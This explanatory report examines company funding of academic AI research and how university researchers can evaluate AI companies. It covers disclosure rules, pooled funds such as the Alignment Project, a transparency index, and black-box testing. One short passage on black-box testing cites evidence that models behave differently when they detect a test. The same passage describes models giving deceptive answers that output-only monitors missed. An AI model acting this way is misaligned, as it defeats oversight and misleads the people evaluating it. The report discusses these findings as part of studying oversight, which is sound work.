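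## Does company funding change academic research, and can rules or other funders protect it?

Company funding is common in academic AI research, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changes what researchers study or find. Most studies count researchers' ties to companies without comparing their results. The clearest evidence on hidden ties comes from research on social media, and the clearest evidence on results comes from medicine.

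### How common company ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla searched for the funding sources of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

They found too little information on another 52 AI professors, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 52 had taken company money, to 74%, if all of them had. The count gives a small award from early in a career the same weight as a large current grant. It also dates from around 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Abdallas warn that these four elite universities may not be typical.

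Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding had received company money, which is again 58%. So companies were probably funding AI professors in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics, rather than singling out ethicists. When the Abdallas widened the definition of a tie to include graduate funding and any past job, internship or consulting work, 32 of the 33 ethics professors had one, so the wider definition is of little use for identifying independent researchers.

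Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation on 28% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops. Company staff alone wrote fewer than 3% of all the papers, so most papers with company authors were collaborations. Readers can at least see these ties, because papers list the authors' employers under their names.

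Counting funding acknowledgements gives a lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public agencies and nonprofits supported about five times as many papers as companies did. The method misses funding that researchers forget to acknowledge, and it may count a paper by a company's own staff as unfunded. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

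Gnewuch and Ruas report that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. They seem to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method makes large groups look worse, and the medians are a fairer comparison.

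The other differences are small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average paper did, but the equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded ones. The work that company-funded papers cited was on average 4.8 years old, against 5.0 for unfunded papers. The correlation between funding type and citations was weak, at 0.133. The study reports this as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is normally the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

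None of this shows that company money made the papers better or worse. Companies may fund researchers who are already prominent, and they release tools that many researchers cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for building neural networks.

### Hidden ties in social media research

In a January 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for undisclosed ties to technology companies in 295 papers on social media, written by 1,210 authors and published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They searched public records for any year in which an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from one of them, or written a paper with its employees. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's own rules, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

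A careful reader who checked the authors' employers, the acknowledgements and the conflict-of-interest statement could have identified a company link in 20% of the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosable ties in 49% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

A reader who trusted the declarations would have greatly underestimated how close the field was to the companies. But not all those authors were necessarily hiding something. A whole paper counts as tied to a company if one author is, and the tie may be a past collaboration on an unrelated subject. Some authors may not have realised they had anything to report.

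The ties were also concentrated among prominent people. Only 21% of authors had one, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, so a student looking for the field's best-known adviser would probably find one with company ties.

Even these figures are probably too low. For journal editors, the researchers could compare public records with the editors' own CVs, and the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

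Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five topic groups based on the sources they shared. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms' own design. Companies may have preferred to fund the study of users, or researchers who wanted to study platforms may have avoided companies. The data don't show which explanation is right, or why papers with company ties received about twice as much attention from other researchers, policymakers and the press.

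All these findings are associations in research on social media, and AI safety may be different. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were authors on at most 10% of the papers in the online tracker of safety research, but the tracker does not cover the other authors' past grants, internships or collaborations. In the social media sample, only 8% of papers had a company employee among the authors, while six times as many had some recent tie. Hidden ties could be as common in safety research, but finding out would require the same kind of search.

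### Whether the money changes results

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects results, because many trials test much the same thing, whether a treatment works, and reviewers can group them by funder and compare the results. Lundh and colleagues did this for drugs and medical devices in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Bosten and Kleinberg cite the review as evidence that studies paid for by drug companies tend to favour those companies. They also cite research that found positive results more often in trials whose lead investigators had financial ties to a company. In nutrition, fully industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion as studies without industry money.

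The medical evidence gives strong reasons for suspicion, but it probably exaggerates the effect of general grants. A company that sponsors a drug trial often helps design it and needs a good result to sell the drug, whereas one that gives a professor a general grant has less control over any one paper and less to gain from its results. But the evidence may be a fair guide to projects in which a company helps test its own model.

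Safety researchers rarely ask the same question in the same way, which makes a similar comparison difficult. Company-funded and independent teams could address this by testing the same models for the same faults, using methods fixed beforehand. Another option, which Bosten and Kleinberg suggest for language research, is to compare researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would help show how much company money changes researchers and how much it goes to people who already agree with the funder. Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that either can bias a field, but they need different remedies. A rule against interference protects researchers from pressure, but it doesn't affect whom a company chooses to fund.

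Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, interviewed 90 academics in university AI research networks. The academics used companies' interest in their work to get their own projects done, but sometimes put the companies' priorities ahead of their own research goals. They had also adopted some of the companies' commercial outlook, and favoured results that would work at large scale and in many settings.

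A preference for general results could discourage some useful safety research, even though it isn't corrupt and plenty of scientists would share it without company money. A test that works on every chatbot is easier to publish and reuse than a close study of how one hospital's chatbot misleads its patients, although the hospital study might prevent more harm. Interviews can show how such preferences develop but not how common they are, and people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

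### The Alignment Project and other company money

The largest clear example of company money for outside safety research is the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total is now £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI. In the first round, 60 of more than 800 applicants won grants.

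UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the institute's later account of the first round describe how the fund chooses among them:

1. Applicants send a short proposal, and the institute judges whether it is relevant, feasible, original and practical, and whether the team can do the work.
2. Those on the shortlist spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned adviser. There were 101 of them in the first round.
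3. Expert reviewers and a panel assess the full applications. The assigned advisers do not sit on the panel.
4. Each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decision.

The fourth step may give companies a say in who gets the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its contribution did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the fund could afford. That is plausible for the first round, since OpenAI joined after the fund had begun choosing projects. But Anthropic had backed the fund from the start, and the rule allowed it to score applications. An applicant who planned to criticise one of the funders might have worried about this, whether or not Anthropic did any scoring.

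Applicants also asked about publication in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). One asked whether funders would have to approve research before it came out. Another asked about publishing restrictions because the project seemed to have several funders in the background. These are sensible questions to ask any fund with company backers. A researcher needs the answers in the funding agreement, because a company's announcement that it supports independent research gives her no legal right to publish.

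The institute also has some power over its grantees. It normally pays them monthly for completed work, and only if they report on agreed milestones. At the end, its staff check that the researchers have delivered what they promised. A government body therefore has more direct control over the money than any company does. That helps if the concern is company pressure, but it is less useful to a student whose research takes an unexpected turn and who no longer wants to pursue the original milestones.

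The fund's subject may protect companies better than any veto would. It mainly pays for research on how to stop AI systems from doing harm or trying to, rather than for checks on how a particular company behaves. The three projects UK AISI chose to describe are a design for a safer kind of AI, an economic theory of rules for AI systems, and a method for making training more predictable. All three could be valuable, but none is likely to embarrass OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI says that companies are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models, while outsiders can explore theory and unusual ideas. This division has good practical reasons, but it would also leave OpenAI to do most of the close examination of its own models.

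The grants are also a poor fit for doctorates. Most last 6 to 24 months, far less time than a doctorate takes, so a grant could pay for only part of a student's research. Some grantees may also receive venture capital to turn their ideas into products, which would give them a commercial interest of their own.

Companies also support academics directly, through fellowships, research awards and free use of their models. The company can choose the recipients unless it delegates the choice. Its power over publication depends on the terms. A professor who receives a gift without conditions is free to publish, but a joint project may need approval from the company's lawyers. Even without forbidding an unwelcome paper, a company can respond to it by declining to renew the free model credits that the researcher needs for the next one.

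That sort of punishment has happened before. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

A company's promise not to interfere with publication also protects researchers far less when the company controls the evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook would set up a group of independent academics to study the abuse of social media in elections, and that Facebook would have no prior control over what they published. But the data Facebook provided through Social Science One had gaps.

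### Charities, private donors and governments

Students who want to avoid company money can look for charitable funding, but in AI safety a large part of that comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers in the tracker of safety papers, while the next two charities, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. The 120 papers are about 5% of all the safety papers, but a fifth of the roughly 600 that the tracker could link to any organisation or funder specialising in safety.

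University researchers seem to depend less on this small group than they used to. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the specialist organisations or funders. In 2026, the share was 16% (150 of the 954 papers whose full text the tracker could read). Most of the recent growth in papers has come from people outside the group, who must be getting their money elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving is separate from the AI companies, but it has had ties to them. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't show that Coefficient Giving has discouraged anyone from criticising either company. But a researcher who wants to avoid any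 connection with AI companies can't assume that a charity has none.

Other technology fortunes raise the same difficulty. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, is a backer of the Alignment Project. The Abdallas repeat a report in The Intercept, a news site, that Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. Even when a rich donor simply wants to fund good people, his funding can reflect the outlook of the industry in which he made his money.

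The gift to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI that Carissa Véliz praised in Times Higher Education came from finance instead. A large gift also has an advantage she did not mention. Once the donor has paid, he can no longer threaten to withhold the money, though the institute may still hope for more. Few students will find such funding, and supporting a whole field would take a great many gifts like this one.

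Donors with no connection to technology can also steer research. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar points to the Mellon Foundation, the dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, which decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. He cites a report in The Atlantic in which academics described twisting their projects to fit. Kumar thinks the open letter's case applies more strongly to Mellon than to Google. He discloses that his own essay had support from the John Templeton Foundation, another large charity.

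Public funding is vulnerable to politics. Budget disputes can quickly affect students, as the fall in doctoral admissions at American universities shows. Companies can also try to get politicians to cut off public funding for their critics. The Abdallas cite documents from 1995 that show tobacco companies working with politicians to stop the US government from funding Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry. An AI company with enough influence in Washington could try the same, even against a professor who had never accepted its money.

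Governments may also steer academics towards companies. Berman and colleagues found that national research funders and university leaders encouraged and helped companies to invest in academic AI research. Where this happens, a student with a public grant can still end up working on a company's project. To keep her independent, a funder would have to pay for her whole doctorate without requiring an industrial partner, or make sure that her adviser can replace any partner that withdraws.

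### What disclosure can do

The mildest remedy is to require researchers to disclose who has paid them. Biomedical journals have required this for years, but the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where most language research appears, do not. Bosten and Kleinberg find this odd, since the same researchers must declare their interests when they write for journals. They suggest adding a simple statement or tick-box to the submission process.

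Philosophers are having the same argument. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes Cailin O'Connor as saying that ties between industry and philosophy have grown greatly in the past five years. She and Craig Callender organised an open letter on disclosure, and an editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* said that the journal would consider the letter before it reopened for submissions.

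Some of the people the letter would affect had no objection. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, said he would be happy for readers to know about that work. He was more worried about what might follow, such as journals refusing to review work by people with industry ties. Callender answered that he and O'Connor wanted "transparency, not disassociation", though he thought cutting ties was right in special cases such as tobacco. He also described the University of California's policy as a middle course, since it still allows tobacco money but requires a special review of each offer.

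Patrick Lin, who also has industry ties, signed the letter but feared the rules might become too burdensome. He said he could not work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years. He also asked how far the principle should go, since religious and political commitments can bias people too, and *Science* already asks authors about relevant personal beliefs. O'Connor and Callender replied that industry is different because it often gets involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Callender added that drug companies once used free trips to win over doctors, so the rules can't simply exempt travel.

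A public register would remove much of this burden. A researcher would list her grants, jobs and paid trips once, update the list when something changed, and refer to it in each paper. Another philosopher proposed this in the discussion of the letter, and the Abdallas similarly want all researchers to post their complete funding online. It would be even better if AI companies had to publish every grant, fellowship and large award of free credits, because then nobody would have to depend on researchers' memories or honesty. The United States already has a similar public record of gifts to doctors from the medical industry.

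*Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* all had disclosure rules, yet in the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the papers with disclosable ties revealed them, with no clear improvement over time. Their own disclosure is a good example of an honest statement. One of them had worked on a $50,000 grant from Meta, Google and Meta had covered his accommodation at conferences, and his university centre had received money and computing credits from Microsoft. The disclosure takes only a short paragraph and lets readers decide how much these ties matter.

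Kumar accepts disclosure of funding but thinks the letter goes too far. It would have authors report close personal relationships with company employees and declare ties on papers they published before the rule existed. He also wonders why anyone would stop at disclosure if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies. He fears that philosophers may use the declarations to identify and shun colleagues who work with industry. Callender has given assurances about the letter, but they can't bind everyone who signed it.

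His argument that critics of AI have career incentives too is harder to answer with disclosure forms. Still, readers can already guess that an AI ethicist gains from finding ethical problems, because every AI ethicist does, but they can't guess which ones have a contract with Google. Disclosure is therefore most useful for ties that vary from person to person and can't do much about incentives that a whole field shares.

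Disclosure also doesn't remove the selection effect, because it doesn't change who gets the money. The Abdallas quote a scholar of public health ethics who argues that the priority should be to end or sharply reduce commercial relationships, because disclosing a conflict leaves it in place. But published funding records would at least allow someone to measure the imbalance and a public agency or charity to support the methods that companies avoid.

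### Recusal, pooled funds and separate departments

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision, such as whether to publish a paper, because of a conflict of interest. Among the social media papers with academic editors, 35% had an editor with a disclosable company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. Editors with ties also handled papers by their current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no independent editor who had done this.

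They also found ties among 30% of the reviewers who had made their names public. If other reviewers are similar, an editor who picks two at random has about a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of getting two who are independent of the companies, and about a 91% chance of getting at least one. So a journal could require one independent reviewer for each paper without much trouble, but a ban on all reviewers with ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

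The NeurIPS rule on shared employers and co-authors stops reviewers from favouring their friends, but it doesn't stop a reviewer with a Google grant from judging a paper that attacks Google's model. To prevent this, AI conferences could ask reviewers to list their company ties privately, and then avoid sending them papers about those companies' products.

Grant-makers need recusal rules too. UK AISI says Yoshua Bengio is one of the experts who will guide the direction and research focus of the Alignment Project, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is among the project's first 60 grantees. An adviser on research priorities does not necessarily choose the projects, and LawZero may well have deserved its grant. In a small field, a fund that ruled out all ties between advisers and applicants would lose many of its best advisers or applicants, so it has to show that advisers took no part in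 decisions about applicants they had ties to.

A pooled fund like the Alignment Project mixes company money with money from other sources, so that no company chooses its own critics. The Abdallas raise a similar idea when they ask whether industry should give only to national funding bodies or whole departments. But pooling does not guarantee independence. The tobacco companies also pooled their money, and their lawyers still controlled most of the grants, even though distinguished scientists served as advisers.

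The Partnership on AI is a more recent warning. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon set it up in 2016 to study good practice in AI with universities and charities. Abdalla and Abdalla report complaints from members outside industry that they had no power and mainly lent the partnership respectability. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed how its member companies behaved.

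To make its money in a pooled fund independent, a company could commit it for many years, give up any right to score applications and let grantees publish without its approval. The company could still refuse to contribute again. But if OpenAI left the Alignment Project, the fund would keep almost four fifths of its money, whereas a student on an OpenAI fellowship might lose all her funding if OpenAI stopped paying for it.

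The most drastic proposal is to move the study of AI's effects on society out of computer science departments. Computer scientists could keep taking company money for technical work, while a separate group with stricter rules studied the consequences. This might suit AI ethics, much of which requires little computing power, but it would be awkward for AI safety. A student who wants to know whether a model deceives people may need engineers' help and a lot of computing power to study its internal workings. If she moved to a group that took no company money, she might also lose the colleagues who could teach her how to do this.

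The Abdallas also want to require financial independence of anyone who claims to study the effects of technology on society. That would be difficult if past internships or student awards counted, since by their own count 32 of the 33 ethics professors whose histories they could establish would fail. A rule covering only the past three to five years, and only companies whose products the researcher evaluates, would exclude far fewer people. A doctoral student could meet it even if she had once spent a summer at Google, and her adviser could meet it by turning down one company's grant.

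## Can university researchers evaluate and criticise AI companies?

University researchers can criticise an AI company without its permission, but they may need its help to find out whether the criticism is right. How much help they need depends on what they want to check.

| Task | Access needed | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Judging public claims and documents | Published reports, policies and websites | Not needed |
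| Testing released models | Black-box access, usually through a paid account | Not needed at the start, but the company can close the account |
| Examining unreleased models, internal workings or incidents | The company's systems, records and staff | Needed, unless the company has published the model itself |

### Judging what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good example of what academics can do with documents. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. All eight authors were at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton or MIT when the work began. They proceeded as follows:

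1. They wrote 100 questions about disclosure. Of these, 34 covered the data, computing power and other inputs to a company's main model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects.
2. They asked 23 companies to submit reports answering the questions, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they compiled the reports themselves from public documents.
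3. Two researchers independently decided whether each company deserved a point on each question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its provisional score and could correct it or disclose more. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average at this stage.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies could receive a bad score even if they declined to write a report. But the researchers did not score Microsoft, Nvidia or Apple, which also declined, so a company can still avoid a score by refusing to cooperate.

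Refusal also makes the results harder to interpret. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as well as the others, partly because they used the reports to publish new information. On 59% of the questions about data, computing and other inputs, only these companies scored at all. xAI and Midjourney therefore scored low partly because they didn't take part.

The average had fallen from 58 the year before, but the drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Only nine of the 100 questions were unchanged, and many of the new ones were stricter. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Individual cases are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI said it used Microsoft's cloud computing service, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. AI21 Labs, an Israeli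 company, stopped disclosing how much data it had used for training.

Some companies disclosed more because of the Index. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues say the Index prompted some of these disclosures. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and its answers closely followed the examples in the questionnaire.

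Academics can publish an unflattering score without a company's permission, but they can't make the company care about it. The Index seems to work best on companies that already have a reason to be open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want assurances about a model before they build on it. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the university centre that helped create the Index.

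Students can get academic credit for this kind of work. Wan and colleagues published the Index in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an academic journal, in 2026. But the Index took the team a year, a large part of a doctorate to spend on one paper with eight authors.

### What counts as an independent critic

Several members of the Index team had ties to AI companies, including some that the Index scored. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which the Index did not score. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. The team also used software built on Anthropic's Claude to search for information about six companies, including Anthropic.

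The authors disclosed all of this and checked what the software found. None of these ties gave a company the power to stop the study, so the authors had academic independence as a group. But a reader might still wonder whether someone about to join Google had gone easy on it, so the disclosure and the colleague's review of his work matter.

AI companies can also be useful critics of their rivals. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the public rankings of AI models, and its authors include staff of a competing AI company. They did not need the consent of the companies they criticised, but their employer could gain from the criticism. Adding academic co-authors to such a paper would not remove that conflict of interest. A more useful test is whether someone with no stake in the result can repeat the analysis.

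University researchers and other outsiders cannot evaluate many of the safety claims AI companies make. Only four of the 13 companies in the Index tested their model's risks before releasing it and published the results at release. Only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat its risk tests.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe what companies usually leave out when they report safety results. If a company says that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests on a standard test, an outsider would need the requests, the exact version of the model, the scoring rules and the procedure for judging each answer to check this. Companies often withhold the requests and the instructions they gave to the people who rated the answers. When a company says that outside experts found no dangerous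 increase in someone's ability to make weapons, it almost never publishes how the experts tested this or why it set the threshold for danger where it did.

A professor who has only a company's documents can show that a safety claim lacks support, but she often can't show that it is false. Laws may give her more evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data they use to train general-purpose models, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to improve companies' transparency scores on training data. Beyond that summary, the Act requires companies to disclose little to the public, as opposed to regulators.

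### Testing a claim on released models

Researchers with black-box access can produce their own evidence. AI companies increasingly claim that their models help to build new models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document on the model doesn't mention this. They then tested what such models could do with a whole research question.

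The team of 24 was led from Princeton. Eleven members were at universities and six at the UK AI Security Institute. None listed a developer of leading AI models as an employer.

Earlier studies had mostly given AI agents tasks that a computer could score, or had submitted the agents' papers to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues thought that computer-scored tasks left out much of research, and that conference reviewers were too inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues instead used the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. The first question was whether researchers could measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its internal values. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data becomes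 less accurate on new data.

They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the usual six-point scale.

They gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other paper 1, a strong rejection. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents chose small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budgets unspent.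 When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables of data using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found similar faults. This makes it less likely that the results were specific to one company's model or agent software.

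The evidence is still limited. The team studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the drafts. Some graders were co-authors of the study, and graders might have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team disclosed this, the reviews and most of the records from the experiments, so readers who distrust its judgement can check much of it. The models it tested have since been overtaken, and the team planned to test newer ones.

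The results don't contradict OpenAI's claim either, because a model can save researchers weeks on well-defined tasks even if it can't carry out a project from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. But they added evidence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had supplied, without asking either company to approve the design or conclusions.

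However, the researchers could not test Anthropic's best model on the task. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, to do advanced AI research. The company may have had good safety reasons for this limit, but it prevented outsiders from checking what the unrestricted model could do.

### What black-box tests can miss

A student who tests a model through a company's programming interface (API) may not be testing what the public uses. Strauss and colleagues note that apps such as ChatGPT often have safeguards that are absent when another business builds its own product on the same model. She might find a fault that ordinary users never see, or miss one that appears only in another business's product. Companies also update their models, and six of the 13 companies in the Index, including Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire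 versions. If she can't repeat a result a month later, she may not know whether she made a mistake or the company changed the model.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite evidence for this from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as well as an experiment in which models gave deceptive answers that every automated monitor that checked only outputs failed to detect. Some safety researchers therefore think that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. It is more useful for showing that a model has a fault than that it has none.

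### Account bans and safe harbours

Safety researchers sometimes have to do what a company's rules forbid. A student testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to ask it for that help, probably many times and in many ways. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it might warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly asked its models for prohibited content. A company may not be able to tell the student's requests from a criminal's. If it closes her account halfway through her doctorate, she may be unable to finish her research, even though nobody has objected to her findings.

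One remedy is a safe harbour, a company promise or legal rule that good-faith safety testing will not lead to account bans or lawsuits. Shayne Longpre, one of the Index's authors, and colleagues recommended this protection for outside evaluators in 2024 and 2025. It has to cover both bans and lawsuits, because a student could lose access to the model without being sued, or face legal costs while her account still works.

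Someone must also decide which researchers are acting in good faith. If the company decides, it can withhold protection from its harshest critics. Letting universities decide would probably benefit their own students but might leave out independent researchers. A neutral body could judge applications from both groups, though this would cause some delay.

By late 2025, companies had given outsiders little reason to rely on such protection. One of the Index's seven questions about monitoring after release is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. IBM scored on all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored on none. A company can score on the legal action question by disclosing a policy that promises little, and the question doesn't cover account bans.

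### Computing costs and missing data

Some academics worry that they can no longer afford to study AI independently. *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, in which the University of California research institute CITRIS briefly summarises a Washington Post article, reports that the cost of computing pushes many academics to work with technology companies. David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, advises readers to look hard at a company's motives when its employees write papers with academics. The summary gives no figures, and the problem it describes is mostly that academics struggle to keep up with companies' breakthroughs, which cost far more than testing the companies' products.

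Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their main agents a model budget of $3,000, roughly a month's pay for a research assistant in a university department. Renting processors for experiments cost extra. A hundred runs would cost up to $300,000 before processor rental, which is a lot for a student but possible for a well-funded group. The team says it could study only two papers because grading takes days and needs experts on the exact question. For this kind of evaluation, trained researchers may be scarcer than computing power, which is a reason to train more of them.

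Companies can reduce the cost of testing their models, but this creates another tie between them and researchers. OpenAI gave Kirgis and colleagues free credits to test GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclose how outside researchers can get credits. A company can decline to renew credits, so it is safer for researchers to pay with a grant when they can.

Even well-funded university researchers can't get records that a company won't share. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 long conversations with distressed users. A student who simulates 3,000 such conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which would show that it exists. To estimate how many people it harms, she would also need the company's records to find out how many such conversations take place and how closely hers resemble them.

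Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that companies keep to themselves: conversation records, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. None of the 13 companies in the Index publishes detailed usage figures for its main model. Anthropic has done more than most, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But Strauss and colleagues found that the tool behind this analysis covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not businesses that reach the model through the API.

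Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers standard, controlled access to such records. They think this is increasingly feasible because commercial software already collects much of what researchers would need. Companies fear that the records could be used against them in court, so Strauss and colleagues think a legal safe harbour would probably be needed too. It would mainly protect companies that share data, whereas Longpre's proposal protects the people who test models. Lawmakers would have to make sure that it didn't also protect a company from legal claims by people its product had harmed.

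### What open-weight models allow

Researchers can avoid many of these obstacles by studying open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on her own machines. The company can't close her account, change the version halfway through an experiment or see what she is testing.

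A researcher with an open model can also look inside it and alter it, which black-box access doesn't allow. For example, the research on personality traits that Kirgis and colleagues used required changing a model's weights to test whether traits such as a preferred style could be adjusted separately and whether this affected other behaviour. The agent ran some of its experiments on open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. These took about seven hours of processor time per repetition, an amount of computing that a university student could pay for.

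AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta had published the weights of their main models, but the other eight companies in the Index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had not. A student who finds a fault in an Alibaba model can't assume that a Google model has it too, so open weights are better for studying how models work in general than for holding a particular company to account. A company can also change its policy. The Index scored an open Mistral model in 2024, but by 2025 Mistral's main model was closed.

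Open weights don't reveal everything about a model, either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed how much training data they used but not what was in it, and IBM was the only company to publish code that outsiders could use to train its model. Without the training data, a researcher who finds a harmful tendency in a model may be unable to trace its source.

### Unreleased models and incidents

Researchers need a company's consent for most of the remaining work. METR and Redwood, which worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, are nonprofits. None of the four organisations that OpenAI has agreed to embed is a university. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models with companies' cooperation, is part of the government.

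Academics may be involved in less visible ways. Only Amazon and IBM disclose whether they give outsiders special access to their models and roughly how many people in universities, companies, nonprofits and governments have it. Outsiders can't tell how many academics have this access at the other 11 companies in the Index.

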